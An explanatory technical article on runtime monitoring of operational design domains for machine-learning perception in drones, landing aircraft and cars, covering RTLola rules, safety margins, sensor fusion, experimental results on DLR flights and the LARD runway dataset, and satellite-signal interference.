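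A verdict can also be inconclusive even when all the sensors work. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that a monitor has seen only part of a system's behavior. For example, if a rule gives the drone ten seconds to descend below 50 m, nobody can say after four seconds whether it will comply.

DLR's software has a "safety switch" that marks the detector's output as trustworthy only if the drone is inside its ODD and the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges resemble those of the training images. Requiring every check to pass increases the share of good inputs that are wrongly rejected. If four checks each wrongly reject 1% of good inputs, and their errors are independent, together they reject 3.9%.

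### Explicit rules and RTLola

Dario and colleagues observe that most ODD monitors can be verified and certified because they apply predefined rules. A rule such as "height between 20 and 50 m" has only a few cases: below the range, inside it, above it, exactly at a limit, and no reading. Engineers can test all of these, but they can't test every picture that a neural network might have to classify as inside or outside the ODD, because the possible pictures are practically unlimited. When a rule rejects an input, engineers can also see in the log which limit the system crossed.

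Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their method because a learned detector would need its own training and safety assurance, and therefore its own ODD. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead describes a monitor trained to predict from a series of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD. That could help where nobody knows how to write the rule, but engineers would have to show that the learned monitor is reliable.

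*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks as its example, separates two claims: that the truck classifies each condition correctly, and that it correctly recognizes an ODD exit from those classifications. The second claim is largely a matter of logic. The first depends on the sensors, and even a correct rule against heavy snow won't work if the truck doesn't detect the snow. The paper suggests tracking how often the truck fails to detect snowfall.

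DLR writes its rules for height, speed and camera angle in RTLola, a language for checking streams of data. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, explain its three main elements. An input stream is a series of readings from a sensor, an output stream is a series of values computed from other streams, and a trigger is a condition that raises an alarm. One of the rules that Torens, Gupta and colleagues generated for the drone is:

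`trigger alt > 230.0 "alt upper bound exceeded"`

Here 230 m is the ODD's upper limit of 50 m plus a ground elevation of 180 m. Their software writes such rules automatically from a model of the ODD, but an engineer still has to match each ODD variable to the right column of the log. They tested the rules on logs from DLR's flights and on simulated flights of a Boeing 737, in which they changed the autopilot's targets to violate the limits. These tests checked the translation of the model into rules, but not the choice of limits.

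RTLola can combine readings from sensors that report at different times. By default, it computes a formula with two inputs only when both arrive together. An operation called "hold" uses the latest available value instead. That value could be very old if the sensor has stopped, so the tutorial adds a check for whether any update has arrived in the last 10 seconds. Hold also needs a default value to use before the first reading arrives. Engineers must choose this default carefully, because with a default height of 35 m, a drone with a missing altimeter would appear to be safely inside its ODD.

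A monitor that runs only when new data arrive would stop if the system it monitors froze. RTLola can therefore also evaluate rules at a fixed rate, such as once per second.

Before the monitor runs, RTLola's software analyzes how the streams depend on one another. It rejects circular definitions that have no clear result and calculates how many past values the monitor must store, so engineers know whether the monitor fits in the available memory. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) translated checked specifications into a hardware circuit for DLR's unmanned aircraft. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) report on integrating RTLola monitors into Volocopter's electric aircraft, whose development must follow strict aeronautical standards.

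### Safety margins

Suppose the error in a drone's height reading has a standard deviation of 2 m. With a margin of three standard deviations, or 6 m, at each end, the monitor accepts only readings between 26 and 44 m. If errors follow the normal distribution, a drone at exactly 50 m gives a reading in this range 0.13% of the time.

That is about one reading in 740. A monitor that checks ten times per second would wrongly accept such a drone about once every 74 seconds if the errors were independent. Satellite positioning errors often persist across several readings, so wrong acceptances would be less frequent but last longer.

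With the same margin, the monitor can be confident that the drone is outside the allowed range when a reading is below 14 m or above 56 m. Readings from 14 to 26 m and from 44 to 56 m leave the answer unknown.

Fixed margins get harder to choose when a rule combines several readings. RLola, an extension of RTLola, instead carries each sensor's error bounds through the calculation. According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026), the monitor never misses a violation if the actual errors stay within these bounds, though it can raise false alarms.

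Many of these false alarms arise when software treats related errors as unrelated. Suppose a drone's satellite altitude may be wrong by up to 4 m, and its reading rises from 160 to 165 m. If the errors in the two readings are unrelated, the drone could have done anything from descending 3 m to climbing 13 m. If both readings contain the same error, it cancels out and the drone climbed 5 m. RLola keeps track of which errors are shared by storing the possible values as a geometric shape called a zonotope.

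The zonotope becomes more complex with each reading, so the software must regularly replace it with a simpler shape that contains it. The replacement is still safe, but it is larger and so causes more false alarms. Krsmanović and colleagues reduced false alarms by switching among four simplification methods according to their predicted effect. They tested this on a simulated robot arm with five joints, with the monitor running on a small, inexpensive computer. For a vehicle, the hard part would be the error bounds. If a satellite signal reflects off a building and causes a 20 m error, a guarantee that assumes errors of at most 4 m no longer holds.

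### Leaving and re-entering

If a drone hovers near 44 m and its readings vary by half a meter, a monitor with a single threshold may switch between accepting and rejecting many times a minute. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes this risk for automated vehicles near an ODD boundary and names fixed switching points as a possible cause, but leaves the solution to future work.

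The usual remedy in control engineering is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving and re-entering. The monitor could reject readings above 44 m and accept the drone again only below 42 m, so that small variations no longer change the verdict. The re-entry threshold must be stricter because re-entering at 46 m would use up part of the safety margin.

A time delay can serve the same purpose. The monitor in the RTLola tutorial raises an alarm about an approaching aircraft only if the aircraft has come closer throughout the last five seconds, which prevents brief GPS errors from triggering alarms. An ODD monitor should apply such a delay only to re-entry, because delaying exit would leave the detector in use outside its ODD for five seconds.

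Designers can also add a warning before a limit is reached. Torens, Gupta and colleagues set limits of 20 and 50 m, with warning bounds at 25 and 45 m. The geofence monitor on DLR's drone reports whether the drone is inside its permitted area, close to the edge or outside.

### Ranges that depend on one another

A speed of 55 km/h may be fine on a dry road and too fast in rain, so the monitor has to compute the speed limit from the rain reading. Yu and colleagues built their stopping-distance model into a unified ODD monitor in 2022, which has separate modules for weather, traffic rules and road defects. Its weather module gives these limits:

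| Rainfall | Lidar range | Friction coefficient | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 m | 0.80 | 60 km/h |
| 2.5 mm/h | 90 m | 0.41 | 41 km/h |
| 8 mm/h | 105 m | 0.378 | 43 km/h |
| 16 mm/h | 120 m | 0.348 | 47 km/h |

Oddly, the speed limit rises as the rain gets heavier. Yu and colleagues based the lidar ranges on an experiment with a whiteboard, a dummy and a car as targets, and the car reflected the least light in the lightest rain. Until somebody repeats the experiment, a cautious design would apply the 41 km/h limit in any rain. It could also apply that limit when the rain sensor gives no reading, which would often be better than stopping the vehicle.

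Yu and colleagues tested the modules separately, mainly in simulation. The car slowed when light rain began and kept to the right of an oncoming vehicle, as Chinese traffic rules require. It also avoided a bump in the road, which the software found by fitting a flat surface to the lidar points and grouping the points more than 2 cm from that surface. None of these tests combined rain, traffic and a damaged road.

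### Boundaries derived from data

Engineers can derive the dependency between speed and rain from stopping distance. When the formula is unknown, Christensen and colleagues' method can estimate the ODD boundary from recorded operating points. They tested it on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. The true ODDs were known, so they could check the result.

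More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either. The threshold was set to exclude about 10% of conditions like the recorded ones, so most of the wrong rejections came from gaps in the data.

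A simpler method draws a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the recorded points. To compare the two methods, Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the vertical system's ODD. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in that region, while their method accepted 4.2%. When they also gave their method recorded points from the region as examples to exclude, it accepted 0.55%.

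The method's score falls gradually, so a monitor can issue a warning before it rejects a condition. However, the score measures only how familiar a condition is. If the recordings include many flights at 80 m, the method places 80 m inside the ODD, even when the detector performs badly there. Christensen and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

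### Uncertain evidence

A height error has a size in meters, so a margin can cover it. A fog detector that reports only "fog" or "no fog" must instead be judged by how often it is wrong. Suppose fog is present 2% of the time, and a camera-based classifier detects 90% of fog and raises a false alarm in 5% of clear conditions. Of 10,000 moments, 200 are foggy, and 180 of those trigger an alarm. Of the 9,800 clear moments, 490 also trigger one. Fog is therefore present in 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%.

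Suppose a lidar detects 90% of fog and raises false alarms in 2% of clear-air cases, and its errors are independent of the camera's both in fog and in clear air. The lidar also raises an alarm for 162 of the 180 correct camera alarms and about 10 of the 490 false ones. When both sensors raise an alarm, the probability of fog is therefore about 94%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. The odds of fog after the alarms are the odds before them, multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate for each independent sensor:

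(0.02 / 0.98) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.90 / 0.02) ≈ 16.5, or about 94%.

When a sensor stays silent, the calculation uses the ratio of its miss rate to its rate of correct all-clears:

| Camera | Lidar | Probability of fog |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 94% |
| Alarm | No alarm | 3.6% |
| No alarm | Alarm | 8.8% |
| No alarm | No alarm | 0.02% |

If the lidar were replaced with a second camera-based check that always repeats the first, the second alarm would add no information and the probability would stay at 27%. Software that wrongly treated the two checks as independent would compute 87%. Real sensors are usually neither fully independent nor fully redundant. Thin fog, for example, is hard for both a camera and a lidar to detect, so they tend to miss it together.

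The verdict also depends on the starting probability. If fog is present 20% of the time, as it might be in a river valley in autumn, a camera alarm alone raises the probability of fog to 82%. Sun's dissertation, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, uses failure rates from earlier testing as starting probabilities for an ODD monitor that runs while the car drives.

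The verdict depends on the probability of fog and on how bad each mistake would be. If using the detector in fog is 20 times as bad as rejecting it in clear air, the monitor should reject whenever the probability of fog exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. In the table above, it would reject after any lidar alarm but accept when only the camera raises one. If using the detector in fog were 50 times as bad, the monitor would reject after any alarm.

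### Comparing redundant sensors

The Bayesian calculation needs error rates for each sensor, which developers may not have. A simpler approach is to check whether two sensors agree. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called a "dependability cage" that does this. A camera channel and a lidar channel each produce a list of detected objects, and a monitor compares the lists.

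The monitor considers only objects in a region around the car, and it computes this region from quantities such as speed and steering angle. It discards objects whose time stamps are too old, because the two channels report at different rates. Two detections match if their type, distance, width and height differ by less than set thresholds. The display shows green for consistent lists, red for inconsistent ones and black for missing data.

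Aslam and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with a stationary model car at one-eighth scale:

| Object | Detected by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy pedestrian outside the region | Lidar only | Consistent |
| Dummy pedestrian inside the region | Lidar only | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the region | Lidar and camera | Consistent |

All three results were as intended, but three scenes without motion or bad weather can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms on a road. The two channels were also not fully independent, because both used the same type of neural network and the distances came from the lidar device.

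Two empty lists count as consistent, even if dust hides a truck from both sensors, so agreement is only weak evidence that conditions are good.

*A ROS Adapter for RTLola* describes a similar check on a drone. An RTLola monitor compares the people that a neural network detects in camera images with the objects that a conventional algorithm finds in a lidar depth image. It marks a detection as a possible false alarm if no object matches it. A check that starts from the camera's detections can't reveal a person the camera missed, which is the more dangerous error on a landing site.

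### Forecasting an exit

A verdict about the present may come too late for a driver who needs several seconds to take over. In *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021) therefore forecast the probability that a car will be outside its ODD a few seconds later, for example after ten half-second steps. The car issues a standard warning when this probability exceeds one threshold and a critical warning when it exceeds a higher one.

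Their simplest forecast assumes that each variable drifts at random from its current value. Suppose the current estimate of a drone's height has a standard deviation of 2 m, and each half-second step adds a random change with a standard deviation of 1 m. After ten steps, the standard deviation is √(2² + 10 × 1²) ≈ 3.7 m. If the current estimate is 44 m, the probability that the drone will then be above 50 m is about 5.4%. If it is 47 m, the probability is about 21%. With thresholds of 5% for a standard warning and 20% for a critical one, the 44 m estimate triggers a standard warning and the 47 m estimate triggers a critical one.

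The random-drift model works poorly for steady movement. A drone at 42 m climbing at 2 m/s will reach 52 m in five seconds, but the model puts the probability of exceeding 50 m at only 1.6%. Ríos Insua and colleagues note that physical models can predict some variables from the current position, speed and acceleration. Fog and rain are harder to predict this way, though a map or weather report could help.

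After a critical warning, the software compares the expected results of automated and manual driving, taking into account whether the driver seems attentive. If manual driving looks better, the car asks the driver to take over. Otherwise it enters an emergency mode and stops, because it is about to leave its ODD and the driver may not be ready.

Ríos Insua and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated straight road divided into cells, some containing rocks or puddles. An attentive driver needed one time step to respond to a takeover request, and a distracted driver needed three. The ODD prohibited top speed in puddles. In automated mode, the car could detect a puddle only one cell ahead but moved three cells per step at top speed, so it could enter a puddle before detecting it. The simulated sensors never mistook one object for another, so the test doesn't show how well the forecasts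 would work with a real car's sensor errors.

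## Do the extra readings make perception safer in tests?

Even with accurate sensors and correct rules, an ODD monitor may do little for safety if the detector's mistakes are mostly unrelated to the ODD's limits. Two experiments tested this on images. When DLR excluded drone images from outside the ODD, the share of people its detector missed fell from 49% to 13%. When Dario and colleagues excluded runway images from outside their ODD, the share of images with an error fell only from 20.2% to 19.6%.

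### Twelve drone flights

DLR flew its drone in the first week of October 2022 at an airfield near Cochstedt in Germany. Mannequins took the place of people, so that the drone could fly over them safely, and six containers took the place of buildings. All the flights had the same waypoints, but the team varied the height, the speed, the camera angle and the positions of the mannequins:

| Flight | Height | Speed | Camera | Inside the ODD? |
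|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, last leg 30 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes, at the lower height limit |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No (speed) |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No (height) |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No (height) |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° forward or backward | No (angle) |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No (height and speed) |
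| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down, tape on the lens | Yes |

Half of the flights deliberately broke at least one limit, most of them by a wide margin.

Torens and colleagues picked 587 of the camera's 6,993 images at random and drew boxes by hand around the 684 people in them. The detector was a small neural network that draws a box around each person it finds. DLR had trained it on aerial search-and-rescue pictures and on images from earlier flights. A detector's box counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the hand-drawn box was at least 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.

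| | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of people found) |
|---|---|---|
| All labeled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of detection outside the ODD. If half of the 684 people were in images from inside the ODD, the detector found about 298 of those 342 people, but only 51 of the 342 outside, or 15%. A monitor that rejected the outside images would then have withheld 51 correct detections, but it would also have prevented reliance on the detector in images where it missed 291 people. The paper does not give the actual split, but at most 59% of the people could have been inside the ODD, because otherwise the detector would have found more than 51% overall.

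People were probably harder to detect outside the ODD partly because height and camera angle change how they appear in the image. A person covers a quarter as many pixels from 80 m as from 40 m. A camera tilted by 45 degrees shows people partly from the side, while one pointing straight down shows mostly heads and shoulders. Torens and colleagues applied the limits on height, speed and angle together, so their figures don't show which mattered most. The figures also don't cover the geofence, whose monitor correctly tracked the drone through four overlapping areas.

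The improvement also depends on how often the drone leaves its ODD. If only 5% of the people had been in images from outside it, and the detector had still found 15% of those people, filtering would have raised overall recall only from 0.83 to 0.87. The monitor would still be worth having, because the detector would miss 85% of the people in images from outside the ODD.

In DLR's test, the team assumed daylight and good weather and measured neither, so the results provide no evidence about sensors for light, rain or fog. The monitor also had no connection to the autopilot. It displayed its result on the video stream to the ground station, where an operator could act on it. The test therefore measures how well the detector performs on images a monitor would keep, but not how rejecting an image affects a landing.

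### The taped lens and the image statistics

Besides the ODD monitor, DLR's software has a monitor that checks whether each image resembles the training images. It reduces the image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average gray value divided by 255. It is very low in an underexposed image and very high in an overexposed one.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colors. Haze lowers it.
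- Entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with gray value i. It serves as a substitute for contrast. If all 256 gray values are equally common, it is 1. If only two values occur, equally often, it is 0.125.
- The edge value is the share of pixels at which a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, gives at least 25.

The edge value stayed at or below 0.01 on the last flight, when three layers of tape covered the lens, and at or above 0.1 on the other flights. Any threshold between those values would have separated the blurred images from the rest.

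The other three numbers hardly changed because of how they are defined. Blur spreads the light from each point over neighboring pixels without changing the average brightness. Entropy depends on how many pixels have each gray value, not on where those pixels are, so it is a poor measure of sharpness. The Laplace filter compares each pixel with its neighbors. In its simplest version, a sharp step in brightness from 60 to 160 gives a response of 100. If blur spreads the same step over 20 pixels, brightness changes by only 5 from one pixel to the next, and the response never exceeds 5.

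However, three layers of tape are an easy case. A thin film of dirt would leave more edges in the image, and a bare concrete pad may have few edges even through a clean lens. The gap between 0.01 and 0.1 comes from one airfield and one kind of blur.

To set limits, Torens and colleagues fit a curve (a beta distribution) to each number's values in the training images and reject values that are rare there. They also use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the numbers vary together. Suppose entropy and edge value have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. An image in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 1.6. If entropy is 1.5 standard deviations above average and edge value is 1.5 below, the distance is 4.7, because that combination is unusual even though each value alone is not. A stricter cutoff should leave the detector with better images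 but makes it unavailable more often.

### Runway images from LARD

Dario and colleagues tested the same kind of checks on LARD, the public set of runway images. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023, *LARD*) made the set by recording the coordinates of each runway's corners, choosing positions and attitudes for an imaginary aircraft, and rendering the view from its nose in Google Earth Studio. The software used the camera's position to calculate where the corners appear in each image, so they didn't have to label them by hand. They also added about a hundred hand-labeled frames from videos of real landings.

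LARD's ODD has four conditions: the runway has standard markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, nothing hides that runway, and the day is clear.

Only 64% of the training images are inside the approach cone, possibly because of how Ducoffe and colleagues chose the positions and attitudes. They added normally distributed noise to the middle of each range, and this noise can be large enough to push a value outside its range. If each of the cone's six values independently fell outside its range in about 7% of the images, all six would be inside in about 64% of them (0.93⁶).

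The runway detector was another small network. Dario and colleagues trained it only on images from inside the cone, showing 22 runways, and used 5 more runways to adjust it. They then tested it on 2,212 rendered images of 79 other runways. For each test image, three monitors decided whether to accept it:

- The ODD monitor compared the recorded position and attitude with the six ranges of the approach cone.
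- The OOD monitor calculated DLR's four image statistics and rejected the image if any of them was extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The OMS monitor looked at values from the detector's last layer. During training, it had grouped the values that went with correct detections and drawn a box around each group. It rejected a detection whose values lay outside all the boxes.

The experiment replaced satellite positioning and an IMU with recorded positions and attitudes, which contain no measurement error. Its results are therefore roughly the best that this ODD monitor could achieve. In a real aircraft close to the runway, an ordinary error in satellite altitude can put the computed position outside the cone.

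### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Precision and recall describe a detector. To judge a monitor, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three other measures. In their general form, the measures compare the expected safety and progress of the whole mission with and without the monitor. Dario and colleagues simplify them to shares of all images:

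- Safety gain: the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- Residual hazard: the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- Availability cost: the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's own error rate. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or reports one where there is none. The simplified version treats every rejection as safe, which isn't always true. For example, a pilot who suddenly loses guidance close to the ground may be worse off than one who has a slightly inaccurate position.

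The last column follows from the others. It divides the safety gain by the share of all images that the monitor rejected:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
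| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images. The detector was wrong on 22% of those and on 20% of all images, so the monitor barely singled out errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have given a safety gain of about 0.041. The actual gain was 0.046, which amounts to about ten more errors caught among 2,212 images than with random rejection. Chance alone would typically shift the number caught by about eight.

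The comparison may be even less favorable to the ODD monitor. Each test image contains exactly one runway, and the detector's recall was 0.781, so it should have missed the runway in 21.9% of the images. The paper gives a lower overall error rate, 20.2%, and doesn't explain the difference. If 21.9% is closer to the truth, the monitor did almost exactly as well as random rejection.

The OMS monitor caught nearly as many errors as the ODD monitor while rejecting less than half as many correct outputs, even though it can examine only runways that the detector reports. The detector's precision of 0.869 and recall of 0.781 imply about 1,990 reported runways in 2,212 images, so it reported nothing in at least 220 images. Those images, which a monitor of this design cannot check, account for roughly half of all the errors.

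Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images on which the detector was right. Dario and colleagues consider this availability too low for safety-critical use. They also conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined safety gain of 0.097 is not far below the sum of the separate gains, 0.127. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the combined gain would be about 0.102 if the monitors caught errors independently of one another, and three monitors that rejected images at random would also show little overlap.

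### Why the drone experiment found a larger effect

DLR's flights went far beyond the limits, with the drone at 80 m instead of 50 m, at 15 m/s instead of 10 m/s, and with the camera tilted 45 degrees instead of 10. The LARD images from outside the cone were probably much closer to it. If the noise was normally distributed and put 7% of the values outside each range, about 90% of those values would be less than 1.5 times as far from the middle of the range as the limit is. An image taken at a yaw of 12 degrees instead of 10 shows much the same view of the runway, slightly further to one side.

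The limits also differ in how well a monitor can use them to judge the difficulty of an image. Inside DLR's ODD, the height varies by a factor of 2.5, so people always appear at roughly similar sizes. Inside the approach cone, the distance to the aiming point varies from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a factor of 37.5. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 m wide spans about 600 pixels at the near end and 16 at the far end. Many of the hardest images may therefore come from the far end of the cone, where the ODD monitor accepts them.

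The definition of an error matters too. The runway experiment required an IoU of 0.7, compared with 0.5 in DLR's drone experiment. A box that is the right size but a fifth of its width too far left has an IoU of 0.67, which counts as an error in the runway experiment but would have counted as correct in DLR's. Such inaccuracies can happen anywhere in the approach cone, so checking the aircraft's position won't reveal them.

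An ODD monitor is therefore probably most useful when its limits are based on conditions that make detection difficult and the vehicle sometimes goes well beyond them. Neither experiment measures how useful a monitor is in general. Guerin and colleagues warn that their measures apply only to the detector and domain they tested, and a better detector could make fewer errors both inside and outside the limits.

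### Artificial fog

LARD's written ODD excludes fog, but LARD has no weather data, so the ODD monitor cannot check for it. Dario and colleagues tested the other monitors on altered copies of the 2,212 test images, including foggy, blurred and noisy ones. The ODD monitor uses only position and attitude, so it would have rejected the same 20.5% of images in clear air and in the thickest fog.

The OOD monitor, which uses the image, reacted strongly to fog:

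| Test images | Detector wrong | Rejected by the OOD monitor | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 22% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 25% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 30% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 19% | 31% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 82% |

In heavy fog, the monitor rejected about 95% of the images, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. The monitor succeeded if its purpose was to enforce a rule against fog, and an operator who never meant to land in fog loses nothing when it rejects those images. But the monitor predicted the detector's errors little better than chance, much as Guérin and colleagues would expect of a check for unfamiliar images.

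The monitor rejected a high share of foggy images, but it didn't catch every kind of bad image. Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the monitor rejected no more of these images than of the unaltered ones and let through 85% of the errors. This corruption swaps nearby pixels, which hardly changes the brightness, saturation or entropy and leaves plenty of jagged edges, so the four statistics probably looked normal.

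DLR has since worked on how to choose the statistics. *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection* (Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger, 2025) describes a process for finding image properties worth monitoring. They report that a monitor using the selected properties can filter out images that violate the ODD or on which the detector fails.

The OMS monitor caught about 20% of the detector's errors on the unaltered images, and a similar or larger share on images with fog, defocus blur or changed brightness. It did much worse only with noise. In heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. One likely reason is that the detector reports no runway when the image is mostly noise, so this monitor has nothing to check. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove obviously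 bad images, because whatever disrupts the detector can also disrupt a monitor that relies on the detector's internal values.

The fog in this test is simpler than real fog. The software lays a cloudy pattern over the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and could cover the runway while the foreground stays clear. The results for light fog are probably the most relevant, because a pilot might still attempt to land in it. The OOD monitor let through 63% of the errors in light fog. A visibility reading from the airport or a lidar might do better, but this experiment couldn't test one.

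### From limits on the aircraft to limits on the image

The weather data are missing because of how the ODD was defined. Cappi and colleagues started with the approach cone and narrowed the ODD in steps. They limited it to one runway because a detector on its own can hardly tell which of two parallel runways is the right one. They also limited it to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not render bad weather or realistic nights. They did not derive the weather limit from the conditions in which detection fails.

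A simplified example shows how the geometric limits restrict where the aiming point can appear in the image. The cone allows descent paths of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, so the aiming point is 2.2 to 3.8 degrees below the horizontal as seen from the aircraft. The nose can be between level and 8 degrees down. With wings level and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the aiming point must appear between 133 pixels below the center of the image and 203 pixels above it.

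If the detector reports a runway far outside this band, either the aircraft has left the cone or the detector is wrong. But the limits on the image are looser than the aircraft limits they come from, so a runway inside the band doesn't show that the aircraft is within the ODD. For example, an aircraft on a 5-degree descent path is outside the ODD, but if its nose is 5 degrees down, the aiming point is exactly in the center of the image. A visible horizon or an attitude reading from an IMU would reveal the difference.

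Other features are harder to express in numbers, so Cappi and colleagues sort them by what they mean to a person looking for a runway:

| Kind of feature | Examples | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Four-sided shape, main markings | Without it, the object isn't a runway |
| Secondary | Control tower, taxiways, tire marks | Supports the decision but may be absent |
| Tertiary | Color of the surrounding land, mountains | Should make no difference |
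| Quaternary | Cars or traffic signs on a highway | Shows that the object is something else |

This list helps developers check whether a detector relies on the wrong features. If it relies on the color of the grass, for example, they should change the training images or retrain it. The list is harder to use as a check during flight, because from several kilometers away the main markings are too small to see and a highway can look much like a runway.

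Cappi and colleagues also require that the images cover the whole ODD and that each property be distributed as it would be in operation. The distribution of brightness and contrast, for example, may differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal because their weather differs. When they checked LARD, they found only a few images in which the runway appears large. They warn that this could bias a detector when the aircraft is close to the ground.

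### LARD 2.0

A newer version of the dataset changes the ODD considerably. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) write in *LARD 2.0* that the old way of choosing positions led to unrealistic landings. They add that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, but the first version covered only single-runway airports.

| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km from the start of the runway |
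| Descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Angle to either side | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Pitch | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |
| Yaw, either way | Up to 10° | Up to 24°, or 18.5° within 2.5 km |
| Roll, either way | Up to 10° | Up to 30° beyond 4.5 km, 15° from 4.5 to 2.5 km, 10° closer in |
| Runways in the approach cone | One | One or more |
| Weather | Clear daylight | Good weather |

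The limits on roll and yaw now depend on distance, as EASA's definition of an ODD allows. A monitor must therefore check these readings together with distance, because a roll of 20 degrees is acceptable at 5 km but a violation at 3 km. Each verdict also applies to a single runway rather than a whole image, since an aircraft can be inside one runway's approach cone and outside its neighbor's.

LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports, from five sources. It samples positions and attitudes evenly within the permitted ranges, which avoids the long tails of the first version. Two of the sources are flight simulators that can produce clouds, rain and darkness, but Bougacha and colleagues still included only good weather so that they could compare all five sources. So for now, LARD 2.0 can't show how much a weather sensor would help either.

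Bougacha and colleagues provide direct evidence about what happens just outside an ODD. Their "Extended ODD" covers values that exceed the normal range but stay within twice the limit. They trained one detector to find only runways inside the ODD and another to find those in the extended band as well. The test images contained 8,178 runways in the extended band. The first detector found 57% of them, although it had been trained to treat such runways as background, and the second found 95%.

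Training beyond the limits makes a detector more tolerant of sensor errors. If a wrong altitude makes the monitor accept an aircraft slightly outside the cone, the second detector will most likely still find the runway. But the better a detector works just outside its ODD, the more correct outputs a monitor discards there, so a strict limit on position would greatly reduce availability and prevent few errors.

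## What if the additional sensors fail or report too late?

An altitude error of a few meters does little harm if the detector still works just outside its limits. A plausible but badly wrong sensor value is more serious, because the monitor may return "inside" when the vehicle is far outside its ODD.

Every added sensor has its own operating conditions. Satellite positioning needs undisturbed radio signals, a lidar needs fairly clear air, and a terrain map needs ground that hasn't changed since the survey. Using more sensors to check those conditions would add more conditions to check. The practical alternative is to compare readings from sensors that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

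### Jammed and falsified satellite signals

Jamming overpowers satellite signals, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver computes a wrong position, altitude or time.

Both have become common in aviation. Six countries around the Baltic found that interference affected about 7.5% of flights in their airspace in May 2024 and 27.4% in April 2025, according to *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025 in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). On November 25, 2026, EASA listed 43 blocks of airspace that interference had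 affected in the previous week.

These figures are for airliners, which are unusually exposed because they fly so high. A transmitter at sea level has a line of sight to an aircraft at 10 km altitude from up to about 360 km away, but to a drone at 40 m from only about 23 km. But drones and cars are closer to small jammers, such as the "personal privacy devices" that IATA lists among the causes.

Jamming at least produces a missing reading. Jamming probably caused the GPS disruptions that affected about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands for some twenty minutes in November 2026. Seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam reported problems and landed safely using other systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026).

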